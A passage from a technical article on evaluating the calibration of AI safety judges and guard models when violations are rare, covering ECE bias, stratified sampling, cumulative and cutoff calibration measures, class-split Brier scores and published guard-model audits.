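Suppose a team estimates judge B's ECE from 2,000 random labels. The true value is 0, but the estimate will be 0 only if the sample contains exactly ten violations, which happens about one time in eight. With eight or twelve violations, the estimate is 0.001. The average estimate over many samples is about 0.0012. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, chance errors in opposite directions add up across bins instead of canceling.

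The same thing happens with judge A. If the 2,000 labels are spread over its four scores in proportion to traffic, the estimate averages about 0.0054, compared with a true value of 0.0047. The stratified sample in the previous section, with 500 labels for each score, gives 0.0057 after weighting. Almost all the excess comes from the low-score group, where the sample happened to contain no violations. Omitting the weights would cause a much larger error than this bias, giving an ECE of 0.22.

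Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers and drew artificial data from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and it was consistently smaller with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

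Those sample sizes don't transfer directly to a safety judge, because the second simulation spread scores evenly between 0 and 1, whereas most of a safety judge's scores are near 0, where labels vary much less. They are still a reason for caution about small tests. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a language model that judged financial promotions against two regulatory principles. Correcting the model's scores reduced ECE from 0.22–0.27 to 0.04–0.10 on 80 test scenarios. The improvement is probably real, but with so few scenarios, much of the remaining error could be noise.

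*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the upward bias. It fits a correction to part of the labels and uses it to predict whether each remaining score is too high or too low. For scores predicted to be too high, it takes the score minus the outcome, and for the others the outcome minus the score. The estimate is the average of these differences. A wrong prediction can only lower the estimate in expectation, so on average the estimate doesn't exceed the true error.

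The method was tested on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same labels for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. However, ordinary ECE with equal-count bins was statistically tied with standard V-ECE for accuracy, so a team with a two-class judge may not gain much from using V-ECE. Even a better estimate of ECE would give rare flags very little weight.

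### An audit of nine guard models

Published ECEs for guard models are much higher than judge A's. Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Six of the models classified users' prompts, and all nine classified chatbots' responses. They calculated ECE on confidence with 15 equal-width bins. Confidence in a two-class verdict is never below 0.5, so at most eight of those bins could contain any verdicts.

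The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on the main prompt benchmarks was 14.4%, from WildGuard, and the lowest on responses was 11.4%, from MD-Judge. ECE varied widely between benchmarks, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% to 33.8%. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident. The exceptions were MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guard models.

The audit also compared responses from ten chatbots to prompts that included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. One guard model, HarmBench-Mistral, had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models are inconsistent across chatbots. They may well be right, but some of the variation is probably chance, because each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 responses. With 60 responses and confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly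 calibrated judge would have an average ECE of around 10%. The noise is smaller when confidences cluster near 1, as they often did in the audit.

The benchmarks also contain a far higher share of violations than ordinary traffic does. Liu and colleagues give the numbers of safe and unsafe items for eleven of them, which add up to 5,071 unsafe items out of 13,727, or 37%. The lowest share is 12.7%, in ToxicChat, and two benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts. In the example data, the share is 0.5%.

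An ECE measured on such a mix is a poor guide to the ECE in traffic. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, all of which are unsafe. If prompts like these made up 0.5% of a system's traffic, errors on them could add at most 0.005 × 0.681, or 0.0034, to the overall ECE, even though the guard model would be just as bad at recognising them.

An operator also cannot assume that ECE will always be lower in traffic than on a benchmark. When violations are rare, ECE depends almost entirely on compliant outputs, and the compliant outputs in benchmarks are often unusual. XSTest, for example, includes 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. A judge that wrongly flags many of them might do much better on ordinary requests, or it might flag those too.

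*Safety-Flag* (2026), a newer audit of language models used as moderators, illustrates both possibilities. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368, mainly because it flagged benign items. If violations were rare, OLMo's misses would add even less to its ECE, while Llama's false flags could add more to its own. ECE would then favour OLMo even more, although it misses more violations.

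### What ECE is still good for

A high ECE is informative even when a low one isn't. At a prevalence of 0.5%, an ECE of 0.10 means the average score is at least 0.095. The judge is predicting at least 19 times as many violations as there are, so its scores clearly need correcting.

ECE also limits the error in an estimated count of violations, because the average score can differ from the prevalence by no more than ECE. Judge A reaches this limit, with scores that add up to 973 violations when there are 500. Its ECE of 0.0047 looks small next to 1 but is nearly as large as the prevalence of 0.005. Reporting ECE with the prevalence makes this clear and provides a simple baseline, since a judge that scores everything 0 has an ECE equal to the prevalence.

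Comparing ECE values is safer than relying on a single value if the comparison uses the same labelled outputs, the same bins and the same version of ECE. *Safety-Flag* compared two signals from each model in this way and found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model. But bias can affect comparisons too. When Roelofs and colleagues used the usual ECE to choose between three methods of correcting scores, they picked the best method for only three of ten models. With a less biased version, which uses equal-count bins and adjusts the number of bins to the data, they picked the best method for seven.

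Tracking ECE over time is harder because the mix of traffic changes. If users start asking fewer questions about medicines, judge A may flag fewer replies and its ECE may fall, even though it is still right only half the time when it gives a score of 0.95.

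## Checking the scores given to suspected violations

Judge A's ECE of 0.0047 is little evidence of how well calibrated its scores are on the 1,000 replies it flags at a threshold of 0.5. It is more direct to compare its scores with the number of violations, first among all replies and then among only the suspected violations.

### Expected and observed totals

The scores of a calibrated judge add up to roughly the number of violations. For judge A, the sum is

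98,000 × 0.001 + 1,000 × 0.10 + 500 × 0.60 + 500 × 0.95 = 973

but there are only 500 violations. An operator who reported the average score as the violation rate would publish 0.97% instead of 0.50%. Chance can't explain the difference. If every score were right, the number of violations would have a standard deviation of √Σ s(1 − s), or about 18, where s is the score of each reply.

A matching total is weaker evidence. If the low-score group held 571 violations instead of 98, the total would be exactly 973, yet half of the replies scored 0.95 would still be compliant. Labelling mistakes can also produce a match. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.5% of compliant replies as violations, they would report about 998 violations, and judge A's total would look nearly right.

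### Correcting a count of flags

Many operators count flags instead of adding up scores. Judge A flags 1.0% of replies, twice the true violation rate. Lee and colleagues correct such counts using the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of compliant outputs that it passes:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

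This is the earlier correction for reviewers' mistakes, applied to the judge. Judge A flags 350 of the 500 violations, so its sensitivity is 70%. It passes 98,850 of the 99,500 compliant replies, so its specificity is 99.35%. The formula gives a violation rate of 0.0035 / 0.6935, or 0.5%, which is correct.

When violations are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the team wrongly estimates it at 99.0%, the numerator is zero, and so is the corrected violation rate. An error this large is quite possible. Suppose the team labels 2,000 compliant replies and the judge flagged 13 of them. The 95% interval for the false-flag rate is 0.35% to 1.11%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.93%.

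The team might do better to ignore the judge and count violations in a random sample. With 2,000 random labels, a plain count has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, while judge A's corrected rate has one of about 0.28, using the formula of Lee and colleagues. The best stratified design has a standard error of 0.08. Lee and colleagues find that the correction helps most when the true rate is near 50% and the judge is accurate. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

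The correction is more useful when prevalence changes and the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose prevalence doubles to 1%. Judge A's flag rate rises to 1.35%, and the formula correctly returns 1.0%. A team that reused the old violation rates, 35% among flagged replies and 0.15% among the others, would get 0.62%. Prediction-powered inference, which adds the old difference between the true rate and the flag rate, would give 0.85%. But if a new kind of violation appears and the judge often misses it, the judge's sensitivity falls and the corrected rate will be too low.

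### The violation rate among flags

Judge A's 1,000 flags have an average score of 0.775, so about 775 of them would be violations if the scores were calibrated, but only 350 are. The team can discover this without labeling every flag. If it labels 100 flags at random and finds 35 violations, the 95% interval for the share of flags that are violations is 26% to 45%, far below 77.5%.

Labelling mistakes also affect this check less than the total. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.5% of compliant replies as violations, they would add only about three false violations to the flagged replies.

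Calibration can be checked on high-scoring replies alone because it has to hold at every score separately. If 60% of the replies scored 0.60 are violations, 95% of those scored 0.95 are, and so on for every score, then any group chosen by score alone has a violation rate equal to its average score. This isn't true of groups chosen by their true label, since a group of violations has a violation rate of 100% whatever its scores.

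The check can also be distorted if flags are chosen for labeling using information that the score doesn't include. Suppose the team labels only the flagged replies that users complained about. Of those scored 0.60, more than 60% might be real violations even if the judge is calibrated, because a complaint is additional evidence of a violation. The team should draw flags at random, or use their sampling probabilities to weight them, and set the threshold before seeing the labels.

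### A reliability diagram for high scores

A reliability diagram plots the observed violation rate against the score. It shows which scores are wrong, which the average over all flags doesn't. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it have scores that are too high.

Scores of 0.001 and 0.01 nearly overlap on ordinary axes, although 0.01 implies ten times as many violations, so log-odds axes are used to separate them. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about −2.2 at 0.10 and about −6.9 at 0.001. For a guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", the log-odds of the score are the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe".

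Suppose the team used the Neyman allocation described earlier and found typical numbers of violations in judge A's three upper groups. The diagram would plot the following points.

| Score | Labels | Violations | Observed rate (95% interval) | Log-odds of score | Log-odds of observed rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 118 | 6 | 5% (2% to 11%) | −2.2 | −2.9 (−4.0 to −2.1) |
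| 0.60 | 106 | 21 | 20% (13% to 29%) | 0.4 | −1.4 (−1.9 to −0.9) |
| 0.95 | 133 | 67 | 50% (42% to 59%) | 2.9 | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.4) |

The scores of 0.60 and 0.95 are clearly too high. The score of 0.10 may be too, but its interval includes 10%, so we can't tell from this sample. The distance below the diagonal grows with the score, from 0.7 to 1.8 to 2.9 in log-odds. This means judge A overstates the odds of a violation by factors of about 2, 6 and 19. Lowering all the log-odds by the same amount would therefore not fix the scores.

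The diagram should show the counts and intervals. Without them, a point based on five labels looks as reliable as one based on 500. A group with no violations has log-odds of minus infinity, so the team can plot only the upper limit of its interval.

### How many flags to label

Let s be the average score of a group and v its true violation rate. The number of random labels that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

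n = [(1.96 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.84 × √(v(1 − v))) / (s − v)]²

The table applies this to flags whose scores average 0.775 but whose true rate is lower. The last column shows how many random replies the team would have to label to find that many flags if the judge flags 1% of traffic.

| Gap | Labelled flags | Random labels from all traffic |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 0.20 | about 40 | about 4,000 |
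| 0.10 | about 150 | about 15,000 |
| 0.05 | about 570 | about 57,000 |

About ten labelled flags would probably be enough to detect Judge A's gap of 0.425. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. At a score of 0.10, detecting that the true rate is 5.2% takes about 260 labels, which is why the 118 in the diagram were too few.

### Cumulative curves

A cumulative curve avoids the choice of bins. The evaluator sorts the outputs from lowest to highest score and keeps a running total of label minus score:

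C_k = (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − sⱼ), summed over the k lowest-scoring outputs

*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends plotting this against k/n, the share of outputs included so far. The curve is roughly flat where the scores are right and falls where they are too high. Its slope over any stretch equals the average gap for the outputs in that stretch.

The curve is at 0, −0.0005, −0.0025 and −0.0047 at the ends of judge A's successive score groups. Its slope over the last 1% of replies is −0.425, which matches the gap among the flags. On a plot of all 100,000 replies, this would look like a sudden drop at the right edge, so a separate plot of the flags is easier to read.

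The Kuiper statistic, also called ECCE-R, is the highest point of the curve minus the lowest, including the starting point of 0. It equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of scores. A related measure, ECCE-MAD, is the curve's greatest distance from zero. Both are 0.0047 for judge A, and 0.425 if the evaluator includes only the cases judge A flagged.

Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in the Kuiper statistic. If all 500 replies scored 0.60 were violations, that score would be 0.40 too low instead of 0.40 too high. ECE would still be 0.0047, but the Kuiper statistic would fall by more than half, to 0.00225.

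#### Comparing the statistic with chance

Lane points out that the raw values of these measures can look small even when a classifier is miscalibrated. One remedy is to compare them with the values that chance would produce. For a perfectly calibrated judge, the expected Kuiper statistic is about 1.6σ in a large sample, where

σ = (1/n) × √Σ s(1 − s)

For judge A, 1.6σ is 0.00029, so the observed value is about 16 times the value expected from a calibrated judge. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to check predictions of which households in Orange County, California, own a tablet computer. The Kuiper statistic was 2.5 times its expected value before recalibration and 0.96 times afterwards. A ratio near 1 means the data show no clear miscalibration, though a small sample can also produce a ratio near 1 when the predictions are miscalibrated.

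They also give a version for weighted samples. In the earlier sample of 500 labels per score, each label in the low-score group represents 196 replies, which makes the result noisy. The Kuiper statistic is 0.0057, only 2.6 times the approximate value expected by chance. Dropping the low-score group raises this ratio to 16, even though it discards a quarter of the labels.

Weights can also emphasise high scores. Radharapu and colleagues multiply each difference between label and score by the score, because an operator is likely to accept high-confidence verdicts without review. They divide the sum by the number of outputs, which gives 0.0034 for judge A. Dividing by the total weight, as Guy and colleagues do, gives 0.35.

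Weighting by the true label is a mistake. Guy and colleagues suggest giving each violation a weight of one divided by the prevalence when prevalence is low. On the example data, this weighting would give judge B a Kuiper statistic of about 0.50, even though judge B is perfectly calibrated.

The choice between measures can change the conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues compared agreement between repeated runs with stated confidence, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on a set of difficult answer pairs. Agreement was much better calibrated by the Kuiper statistic (0.077 against 0.205) but slightly worse by ECE (0.193 against 0.188). One likely reason is that their weights give little influence to errors at low confidence.

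#### Checking subgroups

A team may also want to check flags separately by language or topic. Small subgroups often have large gaps by chance, so Guy and colleagues adjust each subgroup's Kuiper statistic for noise before looking for the worst one. On household data from all of California, recalibration reduced the worst adjusted value from 0.057 to 0.017, even though the worst unadjusted value rose from 0.41 to 0.53, mostly because of noise in small subgroups.

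*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) applies this approach to language models that choose between two answers. It defines a judge's bias in a subgroup as the largest average gap in any confidence band, because averaging over all bands can hide errors at particular confidence levels. The same idea suits a safety judge if each subgroup has enough labelled flags.

### Test-based calibration error

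The binomial test described earlier is the basis of test-based calibration error (TCE), a measure from Matsubara and colleagues. It is the percentage of scores that fail the test:

TCE = 100 × Σ (nⱼ/N) × (share of scores in bin j that fail the test)

In a simulation with 1% positive cases in training, TCE was 3.4% when the test data also had 1% positives. It rose to 95.5% when the test data had none and to 92.3% when they had 2%. TCE therefore revealed an error that ECE had hidden and that affected nearly all the predictions.

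TCE works much less well for Judge A, because the judge's errors affect few predictions. With full labels and one bin per score, the 98,000 scores of 0.001 pass the test and the other 2,000 fail, so TCE is only 2%, lower than the calibrated model's TCE in the simulation. TCE weights each bin by its size, so, like ECE, it gives little weight to errors in rare high scores. When computed on the flags alone, TCE is 100%.

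Matsubara and colleagues require each bin to hold at least a twentieth of the data, or 5,000 replies here. A top bin that large would mix judge A's 2,000 suspected violations with 3,000 low-scoring replies. A team could avoid this by applying the method only to replies above a chosen score.

### Cutoff calibration error

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) look for a measure that a team can estimate reliably and that also guarantees good decisions. They argue that when scores vary continuously, no method can reliably estimate ECE for every possible relationship between score and violation rate. Judge A avoids this problem because it uses only four scores, but a judge that gave almost every reply a different score would face it.

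Their alternative, cutoff calibration error, is the largest total error over any interval of scores:

max over intervals I of |E[(y − s) × 1(s in I)]|

where 1(s in I) is 1 if the score lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. The sample estimate is in effect the Kuiper statistic, so judge A's value is again 0.0047. What the paper adds is a set of guarantees, which are weak when flags are rare.

The average gap in any interval is at most the cutoff error divided by the share of outputs in that interval. Judge A has a cutoff error of 0.0047 and flags 1% of replies, so the average gap among its flags can be at most 0.0047 / 0.01, or 0.47. The actual gap is 0.425. To guarantee a gap of no more than 0.05 among the flags, the cutoff error would have to be 0.0005 or less.

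Proving that judge A's cutoff error is so low would take a very large sample. With n labels, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln 20)) / √n of the true value with 95% probability. For 100,000 labels this margin is 0.071, fifteen times judge A's cutoff error. The bound holds for every possible distribution of scores and labels, and real estimates are usually much closer to the true value. Still, an operator who wants assurance about flags would do better to label a few hundred of them.

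Rossellini and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from acting on the scores. Suppose wrong flags and missed violations are equally bad, with a loss of 0.5 each, so the operator uses a threshold of 0.5. The average loss can exceed that of the best threshold by at most twice the cutoff error, which is 0.0095 for judge A. But passing every reply would lose only 0.0025 on average, because violations are so rare. The guarantee therefore can't rule out that using the judge is worse than passing every reply.

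If both kinds of error count equally, Judge A does worse than passing everything. It makes 650 wrong flags and misses 150 violations, a total of 800 errors, while passing everything would produce 500. The result could easily reverse if a missed violation were much worse than a wrong flag.

### Confident errors in guard models

Lek and colleagues plotted the rate of errors made with confidence above 90% against ECE for thirteen guard models, but did not publish the individual rates. LLaDA-Guard was low on both measures, and Qwen3Guard was much higher on both.

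They do give numbers for log loss, which is also sensitive to confident errors. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A violation scored 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one scored 0.001 adds 6.9. The table shows log loss and ECE on confidence for seven of the models. The averages cover seven test sets, including PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

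| Model | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | Average log loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.070 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.235 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.654 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower average ECE than Qwen3Guard, but its log loss is more than three times as high. It probably makes some errors with extreme confidence, which add about as much to ECE as errors made with 95% confidence.

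LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE and log loss, but both Llama Guard models are better calibrated on PHTest. The PHTest result may matter more to an operator who sees few violations, because all false flags come from compliant outputs. But PHTest is harder than ordinary traffic, so the operator can't use it to predict how often false flags would occur. LLaDA-Guard also computes its probabilities as if safe and unsafe text were equally common, so its scores would probably be too high where violations are rare.

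When violations are rare, the confident-error rate is more informative if it covers only the replies given high scores. Judge A is wrong on 50% of the replies it scores above 0.9, while a calibrated judge would be wrong on 5% of such replies.

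## Splitting results by true label

The previous section restricted the check to outputs with high scores. A team could instead restrict it to outputs that reviewers labelled as violations. This works well for error rates such as recall, which uses only the 500 violations in the example data, so the 99,500 compliant replies cannot hide a poor result. Restricting by label does not work for calibration, although several papers report it as "class-conditional" or "class-specific" calibration. One problem is that these phrases have three different meanings.

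### Three meanings of class-conditional calibration

Sometimes the phrase refers to the probability that a model gives to each class. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every class k and every probability p,

P(class is k | probability given to k = p) = p

This is the "classwise" form in an R package on CRAN. It checks each class against all the others and averages the results. This is useful for a classifier with many harm categories, which might be well calibrated for hate but badly calibrated for self-harm. It adds no information for a judge with two classes, because the probability of "compliant" is one minus the score. At judge A's score of 0.10, the gap is 0.048 for both classes.

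The phrase can also mean calibration among replies that received the same verdict. The earlier check on judge A's flags measured this, and it is valid because the verdict depends only on the score. For the replies that judge A passes, the same check compares an average score of 0.002 with a violation rate of 0.0015.

The last meaning of the phrase is the gap between score and outcome among true violations. Judge A gives the 500 violations an average score of 0.61, which is 0.39 below their outcome of 1. This gap is a poor measure of calibration, and correcting a judge's scores can make it larger.

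### A calibrated judge with low scores on violations

Suppose the team replaces each of judge A's scores with the violation rate observed at that score. The score of 0.001 is already right, while 0.10 becomes 0.052, 0.60 becomes 0.20 and 0.95 becomes 0.50. The judge is now perfectly calibrated on the example data. But its average score on violations is

(98 × 0.001 + 52 × 0.052 + 100 × 0.20 + 250 × 0.50) / 500 = 0.30

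which is half of what it was before. The average squared gap on violations, known as the Brier score on violations, also gets worse. The table adds judge B, which scores everything 0.005, and a useless judge that scores everything 1.

| Judge | ECE | Average score on violations | Brier score on violations | Brier score on compliant replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores everything 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
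| Judge A | 0.0047 | 0.61 | 0.313 | 0.0038 |
| Judge A, corrected | 0 | 0.30 | 0.542 | 0.0008 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.00003 |

The judge with the worst calibration has a perfect result on violations, and the two calibrated judges have the worst results.

The reason is that the judge can't see the labels. After the correction, 500 replies have a score of 0.50 and half of them are violations. Raising the score of those 250 violations would mean raising the score of the 250 compliant replies too, since the judge does not distinguish between them. In general, a calibrated judge's average score on violations is

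(average of score²) / π

For the corrected judge A, this is 0.00148 / 0.005, or 0.30. The ratio reaches 1 only if every score is 0 or 1, which would require a judge that never makes a mistake.

Computing ECE on the violations alone has the same problem. Every outcome is then 1, so with one bin per score, ECE equals one minus the average score. Measured this way, Judge A's calibration error would have risen from 0.39 to 0.70 when the team corrected its scores.

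*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the same point with supermarket sales. A good forecast for a slow-selling item might be 0.8 units a day. If an analyst looks only at days when the shop sold none, every forecast was too high, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. Forecasts for days with very high sales will tend to look too low for a similar reason. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing the forecasts in each group with the average outcome, as a reliability diagram does.

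### The forecaster's dilemma

Grouping by outcome also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. If only the cases where a disaster happened count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. They compare three forecasters:

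- The perfect forecaster sees the signal and centres its forecast there.
- The unconditional forecaster ignores the signal and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes.
- The extremist sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

The table shows their results on all outcomes and on the largest 5%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Lower is better for both measures.

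| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist's squared error over all outcomes is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist scores better on both measures when only the largest outcomes are counted.

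Forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011 show a milder version. Of four models, one that let its parameters change over time had the best (lowest) CRPS for economic growth four quarters ahead, at 0.329 against 0.359 for a simple baseline. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with very low growth, about a tenth of the total, the baseline scored better, at 0.870 against 0.970. Strangely, when they kept only the quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

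The underlying theory concerns proper scoring rules, which are measures that give the best expected result to a forecaster who reports its true belief. Multiplying such a measure by a weight that depends on the outcome destroys this property. The calculation for a safety judge is short. Suppose the evaluator uses squared error and gives violations a weight of a and compliant outputs a weight of b. If the judge believes a reply has probability p of being a violation, reporting a score s has an expected loss of

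a × p × (1 − s)² + b × (1 − p) × s²

and the score that minimises this is

s = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

If violations and compliant replies have equal weight, the best score for a judge to report is p, its estimate of the probability that the reply is a violation. If only violations count, the weight on compliant replies, b, is 0 and the best score is always 1. Weights that balance the classes have a less extreme but still large effect. At a prevalence of 0.5%, balancing them requires giving a violation roughly 200 times the weight of a compliant reply. If the judge estimates a 5% chance that a reply is a violation, the best score is then 0.91.

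This matters less when outcomes are more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes. Similarly, a judge that recognises nearly all violations with near certainty would lose little by being evaluated on violations alone. Judge A is far from that, because only half of the cases it gives its highest score are violations.

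Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should score all the cases. They also tested measures that stay proper while giving more weight to a range of numerical outcomes, such as the largest ones. In the simulation, these measures ranked the perfect forecaster first again. But in tests of whether an evaluator could tell two forecasts apart, they had no consistent advantage over unweighted measures.

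### The case for a stratified Brier score

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that classifiers trained on imbalanced data gave low probabilities to cases from the rare class, even when overall calibration looked good. Because a single average hid this problem, they reported the Brier score separately for each class, which is now called the stratified Brier score. To fix the problem, they averaged many models, each calibrated on a random sample with equal numbers from both classes. This greatly improved results on the rare class with little effect on overall calibration. *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data* (2014) is their later paper on the same subject.

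They were right that an overall average can hide poor performance on rare cases, as ECE does for judge A. But low scores on the rare class don't show that the probabilities are too low. The corrected judge A gives violations an average probability of only 0.30, even though its probabilities are exactly right. Probabilities that are too low would appear in a reliability diagram as points above the diagonal, and judge A's points for high scores lie below it.

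Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) replied directly to Wallace and Dahabreh in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*. They compared four ways of training groups of decision trees on 36 imbalanced data sets. Three rebalanced the classes during training, and the fourth kept the natural proportions. The rebalancing methods had significantly better Brier scores on the rare class, which agreed with Wallace and Dahabreh. But reliability plots showed that these methods tended to overestimate the probability of the rare class, while the fourth method was well calibrated on 21 of the 36 data sets.

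Splitting the Brier score by true label makes it favour extreme probabilities, because a model can get a perfect score on the rare class by giving every case a probability of 1. Collell and colleagues note this perfect score but blame the Brier score itself. The ordinary Brier score, which covers all cases, favours honest probabilities. It is the average of the two class scores, weighted by class share. For judge A, the correction improves it from 0.0054 to 0.0035 because the gain on compliant replies outweighs the loss on violations.

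The misreading persists in Lane, who describes the stratified Brier score as capturing class-specific calibration. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that identify clinical conditions, also found much higher Brier scores on positive cases than on negative ones and took this as evidence of class-dependent miscalibration. Giving positive cases more weight in training reduced their Brier score but raised both the negative and overall scores. Raising all the probabilities would have the same effect, so this result alone can't show that the original probabilities for positive cases were too low.

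#### What low scores on violations reveal

The stratified Brier score is more useful as a measure of error than of calibration. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that its two parts are closely related to recall and specificity. If the operator rounds judge A's scores to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, the Brier score becomes 0.30 on violations, which is one minus recall, and 0.0065 on compliant replies, which is one minus specificity. Like recall and specificity, the two parts don't change with prevalence as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

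That condition fails when someone refits the model to a new prevalence. *Evaluating the three-level approach of the U-smile method for imbalanced binary classification* reports a Brier score on positive cases of 0.954 when they were 1% of the data and 0.203 when they were 50%. A standard measure of ranking quality changed much less, from 0.67 to 0.74. This is probably because a model fitted to data with 1% positive cases gives most of those cases a low probability, as it should.

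Low scores on violations can still reveal a serious weakness. If the judge is calibrated, low scores mean that it can't separate those violations from compliant replies. The judge may fail to detect evidence in the text it received, or the text may not contain enough evidence. These causes call for different responses, and the team can distinguish them by asking reviewers to relabel some of the low-scoring violations using only that text.

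If the reviewers recognise the violations, the judge's discrimination is weak, and a better prompt or more training might help. If they can't, the judge lacks information. For example, the reply "Yes, that's the right amount for you" breaks the dosage rule if the user has just proposed a dose, but the reply alone doesn't show this. Giving the judge the whole conversation might help in such cases, but raising its scores would not.

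The correction lowered judge A's scores without changing their order, so an operator worried about missed violations can compensate by lowering the threshold. The corrected judge catches only 250 violations at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.05 it catches 402, as many as the original judge does at 0.10.

### Safety-Flag's results by class

*Safety-Flag* is a good example of splitting safety judges' results by class because it reports both error rates and calibration for each class. It combines seven public benchmarks covering subjects such as jailbreak prompts, implicit hate and everyday moral judgments. Each benchmark supplies about 200 items, roughly half harmful and half benign, for about 1,400 in total. The labels come from the original benchmarks. As a check, two newer language models relabelled 150 items and mostly agreed with the original labels, although agreement was noticeably lower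 for one benchmark, Aegis.

Six general-purpose models answered the same question about every item, choosing A to flag it or B to let it pass. The developers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. They then computed the ECE of that confidence for all items, for harmful items alone and for benign items alone.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
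|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 15.1% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 40.3% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 8.7% | 18.6% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 92% of harmful items and 85% of benign ones, so it is confident and right about harmful items mainly because it flags nearly everything. *Safety-Flag* calls it "near-perfectly calibrated on harmful items", where its ECE is 0.030, but a model that flagged every item with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0 on harmful items and 1 on benign items.

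ECE by class mostly repeats the error rates. On benign items, sorting the six models by ECE gives the same order as sorting them by false flags. On harmful items, sorting by ECE gives the same order as sorting by misses, except that Llama and Gemma, which miss almost equal shares, swap places. A team that already has the error rates, which are easier to understand, learns little from ECE by class.

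OLMo-2-7B can have the lowest overall ECE of the five ranked models and still miss 54% of harmful items because its confidence is only moderately inflated. It is right on 68% of items and, given its ECE, no more than about 80% confident on average. (The developers left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because they had run it only once and at mixed numerical precision.)

OLMo's strong tendency to answer "safe" depends on the prompt. When the developers swapped the letters for the two options, the share of harmful items OLMo missed in the moral-judgment benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while its false flags rose from 3% to 73%. Gemma's tendency also reversed on two of the three benchmarks in this test. A team should therefore keep the prompt and the order of the options the same when comparing error rates by class.

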